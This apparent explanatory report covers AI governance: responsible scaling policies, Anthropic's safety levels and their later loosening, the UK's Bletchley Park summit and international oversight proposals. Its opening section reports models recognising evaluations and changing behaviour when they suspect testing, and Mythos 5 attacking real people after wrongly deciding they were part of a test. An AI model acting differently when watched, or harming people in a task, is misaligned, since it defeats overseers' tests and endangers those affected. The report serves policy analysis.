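Shevlane and colleagues had foreseen that a model able to recognize a test might behave well only during the test. Two years later, Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that test designers should account for models that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. They recommended using game theory, the mathematics of strategic behaviour, to find weaknesses in tests.

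AI models now often recognize when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites British testing in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. But Opus 4.6 mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers who rely on a model to say when it suspects a test would miss most cases.

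A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026).

It matters more whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. Anthropic looked for this by examining the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated tests. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how much to discount a good result.

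The effect does not always make a model look safer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulations to recreate the British incident, in which the victims were real. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advised testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that nothing is real.

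### The White House accord

The United States has turned to outside auditors, though still without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They then agreed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of their models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, all by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of the board meet by then to review compliance.

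One purpose of the controls is to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This kind of access was the problem in the summer's tests.

Nearly every expert in the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2023 survey supported outside audits, but the accord is weaker than what Shevlane and colleagues proposed. Shevlane and colleagues wanted governments to require audits, and an auditor's judgement to inform the decision to release a model. The companies' pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor who starts in December may also have to wait until the end of January for the internal standards. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding,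 according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

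## Company safety policies and the UK's request before Bletchley Park

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model can release the model anyway, unless a law or a promise prevents it. In September 2023, ARC Evals and Anthropic introduced one form of promise, the responsible scaling policy. A company that adopts one announces in advance which test results would make it stop training or withhold a release, and what it would have to do before continuing.

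ARC Evals, now METR, published the general design on 26 September in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under this design, a company names the capabilities it could not yet handle safely, the safeguards each would require, and the tests that should give early warning. It also states whether it is prepared to pause if a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle, and how outsiders can check that it is keeping its commitments.

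In one example, a model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory procedures for making a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop all users, including its own staff, from getting that help, or else not use or release the model. It would also need security good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights. Without that, it would protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved. For a model that could cause human extinction or automate AI research, the necessary safeguards might require scientific advances, so a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

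ARC Evals hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop when dangerous abilities appeared and continue if they did not.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals published its design. The two had worked together, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the idea in its announcement.

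Anthropic (2023) defined "AI safety levels", or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program is ASL-1. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is too unreliable to help an attacker much. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as a model directly causing something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

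Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model, and that stealing it would be expensive even for states. Before anyone used the model, leading experts had to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each type of threat trying to get seriously dangerous help from it, without success.

Anthropic measured the added risk against search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' models out of the comparison because it reasoned that a competitor's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable, though it took a different view in 2026.

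### From a test result to a pause

Anthropic set its threshold for autonomy at a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks testing the basic skills a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world if nobody tried to stop it. The company promised to run its tests whenever a model's effective compute quadrupled, and every three months in any case. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice as many operations.

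Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. If the tests would first give a warning at 1 unit of effective compute, the danger begins at 6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it reaches 1 unit, sees nothing alarming, and doesn't test again until almost 4. The second test still gives the warning in time, because effective compute could grow by another half before the model became dangerous. If Anthropic tested only at every eightfold increase, the model could pass 6 units before the second test.

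With a result of 60%, Anthropic would have had to do the following:

1. If the ASL-3 security measures were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study how much risk the model really posed.
3. If the study showed that the tests had been too strict and the model was not close to ASL-3, it would write new tests and amend the policy before continuing.
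4. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place.
5. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down the weights at once, and its executives would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its later answer to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

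Anthropic's own staff would design the tests, interpret the results and decide at step 3 whether the tests had been too strict. The company could change the policy only with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It could also loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

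### The British request

ARC Evals presented these policies as practice for regulation. Companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly, outsiders could criticize them, and governments could then borrow what worked and hire people who had done this work. Audits, national laws and international enforcement would come later.

On 10 September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* advised Prime Minister Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to ask companies attending the summit for their safety plans beforehand. Donelan made such a request that month, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The timing suggests the advice may have influenced her, but the government did not credit the institute. It also didn't follow the institute's advice to bring forward domestic legislation.

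The government asked about nine areas:

1. responsible capability scaling, its name for policies like Anthropic's
2. evaluations and red teaming
3. sharing information about models
4. security, including protection of model weights
5. ways for outsiders to report flaws
6. labels or hidden marks for AI-generated material
7. research on the risks of AI
8. preventing and monitoring misuse
9. checks on training data

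Many of the leading companies had already made commitments on areas 2 to 7 at the White House in July. UK officials added the other three areas.

On 27 October the UK government published the companies' answers with a guidance paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The paper's section on scaling closely resembles Anthropic's policy. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, leave a buffer to avoid overshooting them, and prepare to pause. Officials also suggested that companies consult outsiders about the thresholds, tell the government when a model reached one, and report again before release. But they called the paper a "potential menu" and wrote that nobody should read it as mandatory policy.

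The UK government listed policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same seven companies that had made the White House commitments. In its press release, the government counted only six companies, leaving out Inflection.

### Scoring the answers

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, assessed the six companies named in the press release. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, split the guidance into 42 practices. A group of 15 researchers gave each company 2 points for a practice it clearly met, 1 for a possible match and 0 for a failure, so the maximum was 84. At least two people checked every score.

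| Company | Score | Scaling policy in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | In preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | Not published |
| Meta | 48% | Not published |

None of the six companies had invited outsiders to examine its training data or had adequately prepared to withdraw a model quickly in a worst-case misuse scenario. All six followed the government's recommended practice of conducting research to advance AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took this as a sign that the government had worded the practice too loosely.

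The scores measure how well the companies' documents matched the guidance, and every practice counts equally. A company could make up for having no plan to pause with good answers on labelling and bug reports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ranked the companies differently in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). According to a summary with the EA Forum copy, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, Anthropic and OpenAI had the best policies because they took the risks more seriously, Google DeepMind's was much worse, and Meta's was worse still. In the Cambridge review, Google DeepMind had scored one point more than OpenAI. MIRI thought that most of the government's requests were fine, but that company policies could not deal with some of the main priorities at all.

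### The dispute over self-imposed limits

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called responsible scaling policies "pauses done right" in a post on 14 October. Siméon Campos replied with a post titled "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". In *Responsible Scaling Policies*, an index on the forum LessWrong, elifland (2023) listed it among several posts.

Some critics called the policies promissory notes, according to the LessWrong page *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Anthropic's policy supported this criticism by leaving ASL-4 undefined. Anthropic replied that nobody had built such a model yet, so any definition written in 2023 would almost certainly not last. It promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. This was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but Anthropic would then be writing the next limits when it already had a commercial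 reason to keep them loose.

Critics also complained that the policies put the burden of proof on the wrong people. A drug company must show that its product is safe, whereas an AI company with a scaling policy can continue until a test shows danger. This was only partly true of Anthropic. It could keep training an ASL-2 model until a warning appeared, but it could release an ASL-3 model only after experts had tried and failed to misuse it.

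The most politically important objection was that voluntary policies would reduce the pressure for laws or a pause. In response, ARC Evals edited its page on 26 October to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". In a footnote, it explained that readers had raised this concern and had also worried that conditional pauses might seem a good substitute for an immediate global pause.

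ARC Evals could vouch for its own intentions but not for how politicians would use the idea. Still, the company policies probably did not displace a British law. Britain chose a voluntary menu over legislation in October 2023, but the government had promised in March, six months before the policies existed, to avoid "heavy-handed legislation."

ARC Evals also foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an exception. A company could continue if it thought its competitors posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

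### The Future of Life Institute's rival policy

Two days before the summit, the Future of Life Institute responded by proposing binding law in its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023). The first part compares 17 documents on 12 criteria, such as compulsory audits, liability and limits on computing power. The documents range from Biden's executive order to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

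Anthropic's policy met the same five criteria as the British guidance. It met four of them by not doing something, such as exempting military AI or calling for machines to replace humanity. The institute's own proposal met 11. The institute had chosen the criteria, and only a law can require several of them, such as registration with the government. The scorecard therefore shows how far a company policy is from regulation, but not whether Anthropic's was a good company policy.

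The institute wrote that its framework "largely reflects a broader consensus among AI policy experts", a claim similar to one it had made about its April recommendations. Its own table only partly supports this claim. Nine of the 17 documents would require outside audits, but only four, including the institute's, would set numerical limits on risk.

The second part, the Safety Standards Policy, adopts Anthropic's four levels and ties government approval to them. A model reaches a level because of its abilities or, for the top two levels, the amount of compute used to train it.

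| Level | Anthropic's policy | The institute's policy |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No special measures | No special measures |
| ASL-2 | Basic security, safeguards against misuse, and tests for signs of ASL-3 | Registration before training; safety audits by national authorities before release |
| ASL-3 | Strong security before training; experts must fail to get dangerous help before release | Also applies from 10²⁶ operations. A national authority approves the safety plan before training; authorities wherever people can use the model approve a numerical limit on the risk before release |
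| ASL-4 | Defined later | Also applies from 10²⁷ operations. An international agency approves the plan before training and certifies a formal proof of safety before release |

Either condition is enough, so a model trained efficiently, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, could still fall under the ASL-3 rules if its abilities were dangerous enough.

The requirements for ASL-4 amounted to a ban. They included proof of properties such as "alignment with human values", which nobody in 2023 could provide for a large language model. Until the international agency existed, ASL-4 systems would need approval from the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision.

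The Future of Life Institute also wanted an immediate pause on every system that did not meet these standards. Read literally, this would have included the leading chatbots of 2023, since no national authority had audited them as the policy required. But the institute ended by writing "let's not pause AI" and asked only that companies stop training ever-larger models until they met reasonable standards.

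### Seoul, Brussels and the American states

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley Park, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published one, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which had none in October 2023. The Seoul commitments spread the practice much further than the British request had, though several signatories had still not published a framework after a year and a half.

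Lawmakers then made parts of the practice compulsory. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, and one chapter covers safety and security. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Oxford researchers matched passages from more than a dozen companies' documents to the measures in a draft of that chapter. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an article for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund described the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules.

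This is good evidence for ARC Evals' claim that voluntary policies could help bring about legislation, and against the fear that they would prevent it. But the state laws require companies to have a framework and let them decide most of what it contains. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives the framework legal force but also gives the developer a reason to promise less in it.

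Anthropic now keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. This left it free to rewrite its scaling policy.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause

Anthropic had been loosening the policy for some time. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the three-month testing interval to six months. Under the new version, a model that reached the autonomy threshold in the example above would prompt further study but not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. The company said that frequent tests had left too little time for thorough ones, and that the science was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. It also widened the emergency exception to let it lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define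 each level before reaching the one below.

The policy still changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It did this as a precaution because it wasn't sure its models had crossed the threshold. But on 14 May it had narrowed the security requirement to no longer cover theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not warrant that protection.

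On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
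- Governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and growth first.
- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In 2023 it had refused to count competitors' models when judging its own, but the new policy lets it argue that its models add little to the risk others already create. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on this argument.

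Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the old policy, which began with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if others did not keep up. The new policy begins with weaker safeguards and commits Anthropic to strengthening them if others do the same or if it is well ahead.

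To compensate, Anthropic promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside expert must review a report only if it covers a model powerful enough to transform AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and had helped ARC Evals word its proposal in 2023, defended the change. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". But a commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it.

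Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in the policy. In the discussion under Zvi's piece, another reader asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They had always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They also faulted the old policy for giving Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would have been so burdensome. But they thought a company that blames the lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic was. By June 2026 Anthropic was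 asking for a legal power for the government to block unsafe releases.

Anthropic did not break the letter of its policy, which allowed amendments, but a company's freedom to change its own promise is the main weakness of a voluntary commitment. Anthropic kept the promise in May 2025, when the safeguards were feasible and affordable, and withdrew it for the levels at which it might have had to stop while its competitors continued. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The same reasoning applies to every other company in the race. The Future of Life Institute had made a similar argument in 2023, writing that strong competitive pressure would make voluntary guidelines insufficient.

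ARC Evals' 2023 exception for this situation had stricter conditions. A company would first have to exhaust the alternatives and then admit that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's risk reports could contain such an admission, but its new policy does not require the company to exhaust the alternatives before going ahead.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would copy Anthropic's weaker commitments without the added transparency. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This is consistent with what Williams and Freund feared, but it doesn't show that the other companies were copying Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still ranked Anthropic first with a C+,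 ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. Mistral, the leading AI company in the European Union, came last, although the EU leads in regulating AI safety.

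## International institutions and the Bletchley Park summit

National rules have the same weakness as company promises, because a country that restrains its developers may lose ground to one that doesn't. A model trained in one country can also do harm in another. Several policy organizations therefore wanted governments to act together, and Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 gave them a chance to ask for this.

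### Agencies, treaties and a scientific panel

The most familiar model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the Future of Life Institute had cited as an example on 30 May. OpenAI's leaders had made a similar suggestion on 22 May. Under this model, countries would agree on safety standards for the most powerful AI systems, and an international agency would send its own inspectors to companies and data centres to check that they complied.

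The IAEA cannot itself punish a country that breaks the rules, so it refers violations to the United Nations Security Council, which may then act. The United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, can both veto the council's decisions. An AI agency with no other means of enforcement could do little if either country broke its rules.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed using trade instead. The 12 authors included two people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Robert Trager and Lennart Heim, and two from Microsoft. Their scheme would work like this:

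1. Countries agree on minimum standards for civilian frontier AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with its companies.
3. A new International AI Organization examines each country's regulation and certifies the country if it is good enough. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods if anyone in the supply chain used AI from an uncertified country. They can also stop selling specialized chips to uncertified countries.
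5. After some time to prepare, a country must have these trade restrictions in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step deals with a common problem with sanctions, that many governments have to agree before anything happens. The restrictions would already be law everywhere, so governments would have to agree not to enforce them.

Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea from existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, checks how well countries oversee their airlines but leaves oversight of the airlines themselves to national regulators. Keeping foreign inspectors out of the laboratories would also reassure governments that worry about the theft of secrets. Countries without the necessary expertise could ask the new organization to monitor companies for them.

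The threat of losing a market works only if the certified countries are a large enough market. If the United States stayed out, the members would have to give up American AI or abandon the ban. Customs officials would also struggle to find out which AI tools a foreign manufacturer's programmers and designers had used. The scheme exempts AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could remove a project from the rules by taking it over. Trager and colleagues left military AI out because they expected arms control to take longer.

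A treaty could also limit training directly. The Future of Life Institute came close to this in its Safety Standards Policy, under which nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without an international agency's approval. On chips that each perform 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, the rate for Nvidia's H100 used earlier, such a run would take

10²⁷ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 690 million chip-hours

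or 100,000 chips working for about 290 days. That would be hard to hide, and inspectors could use chip records of the kind Shavit proposed to check for smaller violations. But the limit would have to fall as training became more efficient, and countries would need to negotiate each reduction unless the treaty let an agency make it.

A scientific panel would require much less of governments. In October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak proposed that governments agree to one at the summit, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. It would be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess published research but do not set limits on emissions. An AI panel would give governments a shared account of the evidence but would not give them power over any developer.

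### Who first proposed a summit

The earliest public call for a global AI summit appears to have come from 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act. On 17 April 2023, they urged President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene one, according to Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they said they were responding to the pause letter. They disagreed with some of its "more alarmist statements" but shared its main message that powerful AI needed political attention.

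Sunak's government announced the British summit seven weeks later, on 7 June. It is unclear whether the European letter influenced that decision, since its signatories had not asked Britain to host a summit. The pause letter prompted a call for a summit, but this evidence does not show that it led to the one that took place. The Future of Life Institute later told Sunak that the pause letter had prompted "a formal reply from the European Parliament", an overstatement, since only 12 members had signed the reply.

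### What the organizations wanted

The Centre for the Governance of AI held a small expert workshop on the summit, without government involvement. Garfinkel and Heim listed the outcomes that workshop participants had suggested in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* These ranged from company commitments to the beginnings of new international institutions. The suggested baseline was a joint statement that extreme risks from AI were a global priority, similar in wording to the extinction statement. Companies might promise to pause development if tests gave certain results. Summit participants could also agree to meet every year.

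Garfinkel and Heim wrote most about China. They called it the world's third major AI power, but it did not belong to the G7 or the OECD, two groups of mostly rich democracies where much of the discussion took place. Several workshop participants thought China would be more willing to follow rules it had helped to write, and that its policy was still flexible. If China did not take part, an unsafe Chinese model could threaten everyone, and export controls on chips would probably only delay that. One participant objected that a Chinese delegation would make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller groups could discuss sensitive subjects in side meetings.

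The Centre for Long-Term Resilience cared most about enforcement. Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* asks for three things:

- Companies should make more detailed versions of their White House commitments, so that outsiders could tell when a company had broken one.
- Governments should commit to making AI companies report on their work. The centre considered this achievable by November and still a real step towards enforcement.
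- Governments that were not ready to choose specific rules should at least promise to regulate by a certain date, such as the end of 2024.

The centre feared that the summit would be mainly conversations between company chief executives and national leaders. It wanted independent experts involved beforehand, when officials would settle many of the agreements. It was running workshops with RAND Europe and the government's Office for AI, and discussing reporting rules with policymakers.

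The Future of Life Institute went furthest, sending Sunak a complete draft declaration on 10 September. Countries would recognize that AI could be catastrophic and that governments had to regulate it. They would then agree to:

- meet every six months
- spend more on safety research
- adopt national strategies that included compulsory outside audits, monitoring of large concentrations of computing power, limits on open release and changes to liability law
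- set up a working group to design a global agency
- encourage companies to share information with Britain's AI taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Safety Institute

The working group would have a plan ready for the next summit, which the institute suggested holding in May 2024. The agency would identify risks, help countries agree on standards and assist with enforcement. Britain would serve as its temporary secretariat. The institute cited the design by Trager and colleagues as an example. It also wanted governments to consider a joint research laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

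The institute agreed with the Centre for the Governance of AI on inviting China and with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on British legislation, partly because the same people were involved. The experts the institute recommended to Sunak included Trager, Heim and Markus Anderljung from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

### The results of 1 and 2 November

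All 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as did the European Union. The declaration, which the UK government published, does not mention extinction, but it recognizes that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. It names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns, and says that frontier developers have an especially strong responsibility for safety.

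The signatories promised to study the risks together and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which could differ from country to country. They set no threshold and required nothing of companies. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, confirmed to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week later that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

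The countries also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both public statements. Each country would nominate an expert, preferably an academic without large commercial interests. The report would summarize existing research and make no policy recommendations. The project was smaller than a permanent panel, but Clifford told the committee that the climate panel had inspired it.

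On the second day, nine AI developers agreed to let the governments of the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea test their next models for extreme risks before release. China was not part of the agreement. Clifford explained that the organizers had always planned a separate session for countries with close security ties, while Chinese ministers joined a parallel session on the scientific report. Garfinkel and Heim had suggested much the same arrangement. The testing agreement was not binding, and Clifford acknowledged that a company could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

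According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, at least above certain capability thresholds. The participants put these ideas off until later summits.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a discussion on losing control of AI. The summary of the discussion in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) mentions a possible pause in "some aspects of frontier AI development" while safety research continued. It also states that current models posed no existential risk.

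| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on extreme risks | Garfinkel and Heim; Future of Life Institute | Agreed, with China and the United States |
| More summits | Garfinkel and Heim; Future of Life Institute | Agreed: South Korea after about six months, then France |
| Shared scientific assessment | Garfinkel and Heim, as a possible job for a new institution | Agreed, as a report |
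| Company commitments that outsiders can check | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Published safety policies and a voluntary testing agreement |
| Government commitment to compulsory reports or audits | Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Future of Life Institute | None |
| Limits on open release | Future of Life Institute | Debated without agreement |
| Working group on a global agency | Future of Life Institute | None |
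| New British AI law | Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Future of Life Institute | None |

Governments granted the requests that committed them to the least. The South Korean summit took place in May 2024, exactly when the Future of Life Institute had suggested, but this may be a coincidence. Clifford said the reason for meeting again after six months was that much more powerful models were due the following summer and an annual report would soon be out of date.

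### Who attended

The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy. It has 46 entries under academia and civil society and about 40 for companies and related bodies. It also includes prominent critics of the focus on extreme risks, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

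Little is known about what the four organizations did at Bletchley Park. The official summaries name who chaired each discussion but do not attribute opinions to anyone. Other non-profits had more visible roles. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, chaired the discussion of national policy, including licensing. Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, chaired the one on international cooperation. None of the four chaired a discussion on the first day, so their public influence on the summit came mainly from what they wrote before it.

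### The critics and the organizers' reply

More than 100 organizations objected to the summit in an open letter on 30 October. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) summarizes the signatories' complaint that the government had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI. The letter gave examples of present harms, such as being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by a lender, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

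Some academics made a similar point afterwards. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the results "a step in the wrong direction" because researchers had spent a decade developing solutions to the problems of existing AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that attended the summit, wanted a broader definition of safety. It saw no need to choose between the two kinds of risk, since testing before release and clearer accountability would help with both.

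Sunak defended the focus on extreme risks by arguing that the consequences would be very serious if they occurred, though he told people not to lose sleep over them. Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official, answered the other complaints before the parliamentary committee. Mian said that press reports had "massively oversold" the division between present and future risks. One of the four discussions of risk had dealt with effects on society, and British researchers had opened it by demonstrating bias in a model, which gave less ambitious advice when they hinted that the user was working class.

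This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the summit ignored present harms. But Clifford also acknowledged that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk, and that countries still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues.

The complaint about workers is harder to answer, because the guest list includes no trade unions. Clifford had said that the venue was small and the organizers wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). In the end about 150 people came. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government had promised places to people "who have already done thinking in this area". That rule favoured organizations that had spent years studying frontier AI over people whose employers were already using simpler systems on them.

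Sunak defended the lack of binding rules by saying that Britain should not rush to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The summit's supporters judged it as a beginning. *After the Summit* (2023) found it reasonable to argue that present harms belonged at the centre of the agenda, but noted that no other forum seemed about to bring countries together on long-term risks. Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI called Bletchley "largely a success" in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*. The summit met the baseline that Garfinkel and Heim had set in July, but fell short of what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had hoped for, which was a promise of regulation with a date.

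### From Seoul to New Delhi

The summits continued but gradually moved away from safety. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration at Seoul in May 2024, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer ministerial statement. The most concrete result was a promise by 16 companies to publish safety frameworks.

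Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, another group from the Centre for the Governance of AI, still credited the summit series with "remarkable progress in a short time". The group hoped that Paris would keep both the United States and China engaged, but it did not. According to EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, an anonymous online reference, 58 countries signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States did not, and neither did Britain, which had started the series 15 months earlier.

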